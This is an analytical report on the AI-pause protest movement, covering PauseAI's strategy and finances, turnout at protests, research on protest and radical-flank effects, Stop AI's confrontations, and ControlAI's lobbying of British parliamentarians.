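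This narrower claim is more convincing but harder to test, since no country has yet attempted such a pause. Even if it is true, lobbyists could still achieve plenty without protests, including the milder laws that several American groups want.

The same critic suggested that surveys could achieve much of what a protest does by showing legislators and candidates what the public wants. Fournes answered that a survey reveals a potential constituency that someone still has to organise. Polling on how voters rank issues supports his point, because a legislator can safely ignore worried voters who rank AI far below other issues.

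Where the supporters live also matters, because American companies build most frontier AI and British or Belgian voters can't remove an American senator. One potential donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, though he admitted he had no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that a country outside the rivalry between the United States and China could propose terms that neither would have to treat as a surrender. That is possible, but the volunteers would first have to persuade their own government, which would then have to persuade two much larger ones.

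### Emails, visits and marches

PauseAI also tries to show politicians that it has supporters by having people contact their representatives. One Australian volunteer recalled that at his first meeting with a politician's office, a staff member claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, one letter was enough to get an offer of a meeting. If these offices are typical, the first few letters may matter far more than the next few hundred. However, a meeting only reaches attention, the first step of the policy ladder.

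To involve more people, PauseAI uses Activoice, a tool for sending a representative a personalised email in under a minute. Twelve chapters used it in a campaign around an AI summit in India, which produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

This tool partly conflicts with the theory behind it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives pay attention to letters because busy people have taken the time to work out whom to contact and what to say. A tool that removes most of this effort also removes much of the evidence of commitment. A thousand one-minute emails could still give an office more evidence of public concern than no emails at all, but staff who recognise the format will probably discount them.

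Da Rui and Fournes expect most of the signal to come from numbers, a consistent message and commitment. They leave worthiness largely to experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person. Their plan also treats protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency", so they want marches to look mainstream and offer a solution, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

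### PauseAI's money and structure

By mid-2026, three years after it began, PauseAI was active in more than 15 countries. It had spent less than $600,000 in total, according to da Rui and Fournes. Fournes put the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million, more than 28 times as much.

PauseAI long relied on volunteers. About twenty people shared its leadership, and different ones came to each meeting. Since December 2025 it has had a small paid executive team under Fournes, who reports to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can comment through an advisory council. The central team runs international campaigns and handles important press requests, while chapters decide almost everything else. The French chapter is the most independent, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff.

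In the same appeal, the leaders warned that their money would run out in October 2026. They said they needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and about $3.5 million to expand in every area, including paid advertising. PauseAI had until then run on an average of less than $200,000 a year, so even the survival budget was an increase. Paying professional staff has made it more vulnerable to a bad year of fundraising than a looser network of volunteers would be.

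The British and French chapters were both still active in November, but chapters can have their own money, so this doesn't show whether the international organisation found a new funder. On 25 November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and argued that money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates founded a grassroots group and is making the case for more donations, so this view is informed but not neutral.

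### The record of protests

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. PauseAI (2026) described the London march it organised with Pull the Plug and others in February 2026 as the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. The following month, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco. The news site Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

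Reports gave different sizes for the same group's September march. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reported dozens of protesters, while *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen that morning. Both could be right, because people can join a march along its route.

More recently, organisers have tried holding protests in many places on the same day. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes an October walkout held by Irreplaceable, a new nonprofit whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities in November, shortly before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

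| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | That Google DeepMind keep its promises on safety testing | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at peak; organisers counted 500 over the day | That company heads publicly support a pause | Transformer |
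| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | That companies commit to a pause | Futurism |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency | Torrez; Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco | A freeze on AI development and rules from Congress | KQED |
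| 14 November 2026 | About 20 cities | Stop the AI Race | About 150 in San Francisco and 100 in Paris | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | La Nación |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | A pause in developing advanced AI | Yeni Şafak |

London's protests have clearly grown since 2025, but less steadily than the organisers suggest. In PauseAI's press release for the February march, Joseph Miller said that every protest was bigger than the last, but he has admitted that the one in February 2025 was not. The word "hundreds" is also too vague to show whether November's march was larger than the previous February's.

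Politicians who judge public concern by the size of a protest can be misled, because turnout also depends on when the protest is held. In San Francisco, turnout fell from nearly 200 in March to a few dozen in September, then recovered to about 150 in November. The September march was the smallest even though it took place nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, around the time PauseAI's sign-ups peaked. It began on a Thursday morning, when most people were at work, while the March and November protests fell on weekends.

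The crowds are also too small to matter much to an individual legislator. Britain has 650 parliamentary constituencies, so 300 marchers is fewer than one for every two constituencies, and most of them probably live in or near London. If San Francisco's two dozen were typical of the October walkout, about 1,200 people took part across the United States, though turnout may have been much higher on some campuses.

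The protests now make more sense as a signal to politicians because their demands have shifted from companies to governments. The February and March protests were mainly aimed at company heads. In September the marchers finished at San Francisco's City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency. The October walkout asked Congress for legislation, and the November rallies asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty. Voters can punish a member of Congress for ignoring them, but Xi doesn't face competitive elections, so he had little reason to care how many people attended.

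Organisers don't always make clear that they are worried about extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk at the February march, but one participant complained that a PauseAI speaker had never mentioned it. Pull the Plug planned another London march for 5 December, and its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage but not extinction. A large turnout would be evidence of discontent about AI, but politicians would learn much less from it about how many people fear losing control of AI.

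Organisers also have to persuade politicians that the crowd is genuine. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to prepare the October walkouts, and quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a fake grassroots movement. The article adds that the group's public pages didn't name its donors and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety.

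Unions and political parties pay organisers too, and a student who walks out of class unpaid still shows some commitment. Paying the marchers would be far more damaging, but Protos doesn't report that anyone did. The hidden donors are a more serious problem, because opponents can tell a legislator that a few rich people are behind the protest, and she has no easy way to check.

### What studies of larger protests found

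Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's theory on politicians in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed elected officials in Belgium television news reports of a demonstration, altered to make the protesters appear more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. The officials then rated how important the issue was, gave their own position and said what they intended to do about it.

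The signals affected all three of the officials' answers, and numbers and unity had the most influence. The officials' existing views also strongly influenced their answers, but Wouters and Walgrave found little sign that those views changed the signals' effect. This is the best available evidence that politicians read protests roughly as Tilly described. The study's main limitation is that it measured only what officials said they intended to do after watching a clip, with nobody lobbying them on the other side.

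Outside the laboratory, the effects of protests are hard to measure because large protests tend to occur where people already support the cause. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem by studying the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places but not in others. The researchers compared rainy and dry places that had been equally likely to get rain that day to estimate the effects of larger rallies.

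Where the weather was good, the movement was stronger afterwards and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester brought the party roughly seven to fourteen extra votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 in *Agenda Seeding* (2020). The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Using rainfall in a similar way, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

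The most discouraging results come from the economists Gethin and Pons, who used a database of nearly all protests in the United States to identify 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on causes including gun control, immigration and the environment. They compared Twitter activity, Google searches and frequent surveys before and after each movement began, and between areas with many protests and areas with few. Protests caused a lot of online activity but hardly changed political attitudes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd, which shifted views on racial discrimination and increased votes for the Democrats.

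For the other movements, Gethin and Pons describe their results as precise null effects, meaning that the estimates were close to zero and had narrow margins of error. This is stronger evidence of little or no effect than just failing to detect one.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because Wouters and Walgrave studied politicians, whereas Gethin and Pons studied the public. A legislator might respond to a march because she thinks the marchers will vote on the issue, even if the march persuades no one in the wider public. PauseAI's theory requires only that legislators respond in this way.

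The findings on votes conflict more directly. Madestam and colleagues found a large effect, while Gethin and Pons usually found none. The choice of cases probably explains some of the difference. Madestam and Wasow studied movements that were already famous for having changed American politics. Gethin and Pons started from a list of nearly all protests, so their results are a better guide to what an ordinary large movement can expect.

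Organisation may also matter. The Tea Party's first rallies helped build a lasting movement, while Gethin and Pons note that recent movements tend to be spontaneous and lack stable leadership. If so, that would support PauseAI's decision to spend its money on training organisers. But the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the ones that changed opinion, were also largely spontaneous.

The weather studies rest on the assumption that rain on the day affected later politics only by keeping protesters at home. In a paper on this method, the political scientist Jonathan Mellon counted 194 other variables linked to the weather that could break that assumption. Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same rain, so a study of many counties may contain fewer independent comparisons than it seems to. The Tea Party estimate of seven votes for every protester may still be right, but these problems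 make it too uncertain for a campaign to rely on.

### Applying the studies to AI

Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, more than a thousand times as many as marched in London in February 2026. But the rallies were spread across more than 500 places, so the average crowd was probably around a thousand, only a few times London's. AI groups mainly lack rallies of that size in hundreds of towns on the same day. Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race have copied the simultaneous format, but the local crowds that reporters counted ranged from about two dozen to 150.

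Most of the movements in these studies also had an obvious party to support. A conservative inspired by a Tea Party rally knew to vote Republican. Someone inspired by an AI protest has no such obvious choice, so politicians have less reason to fear losing votes, though this could change if one party adopted the issue.

Politicians' unfamiliarity with AI existential risk could make protests about it either more or less influential. Many politicians haven't yet taken a position, so they have less to retract, and staff in an office that has never had a letter about AI may notice a small demonstration. But legislators already know that a campaign about taxes or guns can unseat them, and they have never seen anyone lose a seat over superintelligence, so they may feel less electoral pressure from a protest about AI.

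A small crowd could weaken the case. If a minister has read a poll showing widespread fear of AI and then sees 150 people outside her office, she may reasonably conclude that few of those polled feel strongly about it. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, larger crowds were more persuasive than smaller ones. Groups that can't draw a large crowd might do better to send five local voters to a legislator's office, where nobody expects a crowd.

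### Can small protests work?

Critics of the claim that small protests work object that almost all the evidence comes from large ones. Researchers tend to study movements that have already become influential, which makes protest look more effective than it usually is. The usual defence is that reviewers leave out small protests only because hardly anyone has studied them. That answers the charge of bias against reviewers, but it concedes that there is no good evidence about small protests, such as a march of 300 people.

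Defenders also point out that several independent studies have found effects. If protests did nothing, and each study had a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident, the odds of five studies all doing so would be about one in three million. But this calculation assumes that researchers also publish the studies that find no effect. If they ran 100 studies and published only the positive ones, about five would appear in print even if protests did nothing. Gethin and Pons' results suggest that unpublished null results are a real concern.

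A protest can bias surveys taken after it by making support for the cause seem expected, so people may tell an interviewer that they support it when they don't. Comparing their answers with a survey taken before the protest removes any bias that was the same in both, but not bias that the protest created. Defenders of this method reply that when most people dislike the protesters, any social pressure should push answers away from support. This isn't decisive, because someone can dislike the people blocking a road and still feel that a decent person ought to support their cause.

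A better defence of small protests is that they cost little to organise, so a march of 300 could be worthwhile even if it influenced only one or two legislators, an effect far too small for a national survey to detect. It may also help without impressing anyone in parliament that day. Da Rui and Fournes note that newspapers including the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian illustrated articles about public concern with pictures from protests where placards called for a pause. Miller described the small protest of 2025 as a step towards the larger one in 2026. This resembles the finding by Madestam and colleagues that well-attended first rallies led to a stronger movement.

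PauseAI could test part of this. It could pick 40 legislators who had said nothing about AI, choose 20 at random, and have local volunteers hold a small, polite demonstration outside each of those 20 offices. A few months later it could compare how many in each group had replied to a letter, agreed to a meeting or signed a statement. Such a trial would miss small effects, but it should show a difference if small protests strongly influence politicians who have never heard from their voters about AI.

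## How confrontational groups affect moderate ones

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the change in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same movement. For example, a legislator who agrees to meet PauseAI's volunteers may treat them differently if she has seen news footage of other activists blocking an AI company's doors, even though PauseAI doesn't control those activists.

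Confrontational groups can help or harm moderate ones. A group that politely asks for a meeting may look more reasonable beside one that blocks doors, which psychologists call a contrast effect. But people may instead assume that everyone who fears AI is much the same, and blame the polite group for what the confrontational one did.

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate groups raised more money when radical action was at its height, which Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites as historical evidence that radicals can help moderates. However, donors were also reacting to other events of the 1960s, so the timing alone can't show that the radicals caused the increase.

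### Tactics matter more than demands

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two online experiments. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The second group was always moderate, with the same description throughout. They varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, so some participants read about a group with radical tactics but moderate demands, and others about the reverse.

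The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, used animal rights groups. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood, and the radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals. The second, with 1,656 participants, used climate groups. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars, and the radical demand was to end all fossil fuels within a year. In both experiments, the moderate tactics were peaceful demonstrations and teaching events.

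| Rating of the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In each experiment, radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate group, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary).

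Radical demands had even less effect. In the climate experiment, they did not significantly change any rating of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify with the moderate group slightly more but didn't increase their support for it.

The experiments give little reason to think that an extreme demand helps moderates by itself, which casts some doubt on PauseAI US's hope that asking for a pause will make milder measures seem respectable. But the experiments measured reactions to groups within minutes, while PauseAI US hopes to change attitudes to policies over years.

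In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

The design probably favoured a positive result. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments can't show whether a moderate group with no rivals would benefit if a radical one appeared.

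Outside an experiment, moderates can publicly distance themselves from radicals, which the researchers expect to increase the benefit to moderates. Opponents can also try to tie the two groups together, which the researchers expect to reduce that benefit or even turn it into a loss. Whether radicals help moderates may therefore depend largely on whether the public can tell them apart.

### Evidence from a motorway blockade

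In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the blockade. It found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks.

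This study has the advantage of measuring reactions to a real protest. Its main weakness is that news of the blockade reached the whole country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The United Nations climate summit took place the same month, and people who followed the news closely would have heard about both. Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the earlier experiments, so the two best-known positive results are not fully independent.

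Other researchers have not found this benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, made people less willing to join the movement, and did not benefit a more moderate group.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with invented newspaper articles. In one, with 485 participants, radicals increased support for moderates in a British campaign about university catering. In the other, with 455 participants, the main effect of radicals in an American campaign against fracking was to reduce support for themselves.

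Findings also conflict on whether radical protests damage the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but not off climate action. Yet in six earlier experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg ran both sets of research, so the conflict isn't just between rival teams.

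Disruption usually makes the groups that use it less popular, and any benefit to moderate groups is small and uncertain. Helping moderates is therefore a poor reason to start a disruptive group, though there may be other reasons to.

None of these studies covered AI risk, where moderate groups could well benefit less. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years before the M25 blockade, so people could easily compare it with Just Stop Oil. Someone who sees a report about Stop AI may never have heard of a moderate AI group.

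### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Stop AI grew out of Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter's dispute with PauseAI over civil disobedience. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune, "I kicked them out". The two men then took part in protests against OpenAI. In November 2025, the group made national headlines when a member of its legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter went to jail the following month for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

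Reichstadter had already tried a quieter form of confrontation. On 1 September 2025, he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. He wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI, and told Futurism that if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not agree, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

Michaël Trazzi began a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he said he was there to support Reichstadter and called on the company's managers and employees to do everything they could to stop the race. By the middle of the month, a third man had joined them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

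The strikes drew press coverage but did not achieve their demands. The San Francisco Standard interviewed two of the strikers by video call, and Futurism covered Reichstadter's strike on its third day and again on its ninth, when he was still waiting for Amodei to acknowledge him. Neither company stopped developing frontier AI. Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, but by then the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation had given him more obvious reasons to do so.

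The radical flank experiments are a poor guide to hunger strikes, because hunger strikers don't block anyone's way and mainly risk their own health. People might pity them, or think they are unwell, without becoming angry. Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike, later moved to conventional protest with Stop the AI Race.

More disruptive protests continued that summer. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police arrested them, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

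### Pull the Plug's disruptions

Pull the Plug, launched in January 2026, has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. In September, one of its members interrupted a London conference on AI with a speech, and event staff removed her while she was still talking. The speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post.

A few weeks later, three activists entered a hotel where an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia was due to address an industry dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" while the third filmed them. They too were forced out, but they posted the video online.

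These actions reached a large audience with very little effort. But liking a video takes even less effort than sending a one-minute email, so a politician can learn almost nothing from 153,000 likes about how people will vote.

*Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* reports that the activist's speech mentioned a 10% chance of AI destroying everyone within ten years, as well as drought caused by data centres and poverty in local communities. Covering all three may have widened the speech's appeal, but it is hard to know which of these worries the viewers shared as a result.

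Viewers could easily confuse Pull the Plug with other campaigns. On 23 September, students interrupted Nvidia's head of sustainability at a panel in New York. The Indian Express' *Student protesters confront NVIDIA executive over AI's climate impact* says the students complained about carbon emissions and the use of AI-related technology in Israel. Simpson and colleagues suggest that flank effects might spread between neighbouring movements like these, but they didn't test this.

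Emma, one of the activists at the hotel, gave a different reason for disruption. She is a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, and Formosa Deportiva quotes her as wanting to show people that they "don't have to feel powerless". Confrontation might therefore help the movement by recruiting people who are already worried, even if it persuades nobody else.

### Violence and threats

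In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Fortune reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

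On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Wall Street Journal). His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis.

The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI also condemned the attack and said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

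Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, promised to "double down" on lawful advocacy but feared that attacks like the one on Sam Altman would give the whole movement a bad name (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, CNN). Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organising now mattered even more because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

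Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, thinks their warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without an explicit call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can also make them more extreme. Both could be right, since someone might become more frightened by reading about extinction but less likely to turn violent after finding a peaceful way to act. A single case can't show which influence is usually stronger.

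Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told CNN that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage". This is his informed opinion rather than a research finding about AI. Omar Wasow's research gives a reason for doubt, since he found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans.

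The attack also showed how easily outsiders can group all critics of AI together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, a colleague who works on AI safety, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers", although he viewed Lehane's remarks more favourably after reading them in full.

News organisations were already blurring the differences before the attack. In November 2025, PauseAI complained to Transformer about being labelled "anti-AI", and Transformer clarified its article. After the attack, CNN and Fortune both used "anti-AI" in their headlines. However clearly PauseAI condemns violence, readers who see only the headline won't learn how it differs from others given the same label.

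### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI's leaders nevertheless think that a movement needs several kinds of group. They draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who argued that successful movements fill four roles and tend to stall when one is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply them to AI as follows:

- **Citizens** understand the danger and make it normal to worry about it. This role includes science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and researchers who leave AI companies over safety.
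- **Rebels** force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.
- **Change agents** organise concerned citizens into a lasting political force. PauseAI puts itself here.
- **Reformers** work through institutions by briefing politicians and drafting policy. PauseAI's examples are ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that also develops policy proposals.

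Da Rui and Fournes expect many readers to see PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests, but they intend the protests as a signal to politicians.

The paper doesn't name any rebel groups, but describes them as "entities building on general anti-AI sentiment". This fits Pull the Plug better than Stop AI, which has a specific demand about superintelligence. Stop AI is a rebel group because of its tactics, and according to the flank experiments, tactics are what matter for the effect on moderate groups.

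Da Rui and Fournes rule out alliances with groups they expect to encourage violence because they think such a link could be catastrophic for PauseAI unless it responded quickly. They also promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

This policy is sensible even if radicals do help moderates. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more when they distance themselves from radicals, so PauseAI could gain from Stop AI's protests while having nothing to do with them. But it could not safely rely on that gain, because it has no say in what Stop AI does next.

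### Can groups divide the work without a coalition?

Groups don't need to negotiate with each other for a flank effect to occur. If Stop AI blocks an office and a worried legislator then agrees to meet ControlAI, Stop AI's protest has helped ControlAI get the meeting. Groups that disagree too much to form a coalition can still benefit this way.

British climate activism provides a possible model. Around the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion moved from disruption towards larger protests with less risk of arrest, and drew 30,000 people to Parliament Square that April. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* argues that it could do this because Just Stop Oil was already taking direct action. But many people were involved in both groups, so this division of roles may have been less spontaneous than it looked.

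An informal division of labour can't replace a coalition in negotiations. If OpenAI offered to support a treaty in return for an end to disruption, PauseAI could accept only on its own behalf. Stop AI would still want a permanent ban, and Pull the Plug would still want citizens' assemblies. Similarly, no one could tell a legislator which law would be enough to satisfy the whole movement.

Groups could solve part of this by agreeing on a message while keeping their tactics separate. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that when radical and moderate groups stress similar grievances, the attention radicals attract can help moderates be heard. But the more the groups have in common, the harder it is for the public to tell them apart. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug made their February march larger by organising it together, but also gave people who dislike Pull the Plug's later disruptions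 a reason to blame PauseAI.

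## One organisation lobbying lawmakers: two British cases

ControlAI has lobbied British lawmakers directly since late 2024, mostly through private briefings. PauseAI UK, better known for its marches, organised a narrower effort in August 2025, an open letter from politicians to Google DeepMind. Dozens of politicians have put their names to each group's campaign. Neither campaign has led to a law, which in Britain usually requires the support of ministers.

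### How ControlAI recruits a politician

ControlAI's staff begin by writing to politicians they have never met. They explain to those who agree to a briefing why superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a short statement. ControlAI then publishes the names of those who sign. The last step is for the politicians to act in parliament, for example by opening a debate or tabling an amendment. This work is part of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, under which it also briefs civil servants and journalists.

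The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes it fairly easy to sign. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatories also say that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

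A politician can sign ControlAI's statement without taking a position on extinction, because it only reports what other people have said about that risk. The promise of regulation comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking her own government to keep a campaign promise. The statement also leaves out the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, so signatories don't necessarily support one. The claim about national security is bolder, but someone who accepts it might still prefer safety standards to a ban.

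### The record to May 2026

The most detailed account of the campaign is an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after ControlAI began its cold outreach, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. Over this period it had 9 to 15 full-time staff, about three of whom worked on the British parliament.

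Of the politicians who attended a meeting and didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started, which makes it a fairer test of the briefings. Even if the rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories probably didn't need a briefing to persuade them.

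Politicians who accept an unsolicited invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so it doesn't follow that half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI could meet every member.

ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for writing to politicians. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which ControlAI estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. This is some evidence against PauseAI's theory that politicians need to see a constituency before they will act, at least when the act is only signing. But some politicians may have accepted a briefing because voters had already written to them about AI.

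The total seems to have grown little over the next three months. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave it as more than 125. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the 32 devolved politicians may no longer be in office. Elections can shrink lists of supporters quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits Conservative MPs, fell from more than 130 supporters to 49 after the 2024 general election.

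### Was the campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Two of the eight are especially useful for checking this. The People's Pledge, launched in 2011, asked MPs to support a referendum on membership of the European Union. Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. The monthly rates below come from dividing the assessment's totals by each campaign's length.

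| Campaign | Length | Lawmakers who signed | Lawmakers a month | MPs who signed | MPs a month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 125 | 7.8 | About 46 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | About 12 months | 87 | 7.3 | 87 | 7.3 | About 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | About 5½ years | 246 | 3.7 | 192 | 2.9 | About 1–2 |

When all lawmakers count equally, ControlAI is slightly ahead of the People's Pledge and more than twice as fast as Zero Hour. Counting only MPs, it recruited at less than half the speed of the People's Pledge and at the same speed as Zero Hour. (Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign from 2005, averaged nearly ten MPs a month, though they signed a parliamentary motion that commits its supporters to very little.)

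MPs are worth looking at separately because governments need a majority in the Commons, and MPs risk their careers when they embarrass their own party. Peers don't face elections, and members of the devolved legislatures have no vote on a Westminster bill. Support from either group can still bring publicity and expertise, but it puts less pressure on a minister.

The claim about resources also depends on the measure. For each person working on Parliament, ControlAI gained about 2.6 lawmakers a month, the People's Pledge between 1.5 and 2.4, and Zero Hour between 1.9 and 3.7. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI's rate falls to about one, the lowest of the three. But Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to help it, so its small staff doesn't mean it had few resources.

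Another of the comparisons depends on who is included. The assessment puts ControlAI's 125 signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge from the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The 8.9% figure implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of Westminster alone, so it seems to include the 32 devolved politicians who signed but leave other devolved politicians out of the total. With Westminster signatories only, ControlAI's share would be about 6.6%, slightly below the 6.8% of councillors.

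The best argument for ControlAI is that it had a harder subject. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The People's Pledge drew on widespread Euroscepticism. Polls before its launch put support for a referendum at 61%, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already passed a Climate Change Act and adopted a net zero target. It is impressive that three people persuaded about 46 MPs to sign anything about superintelligence.

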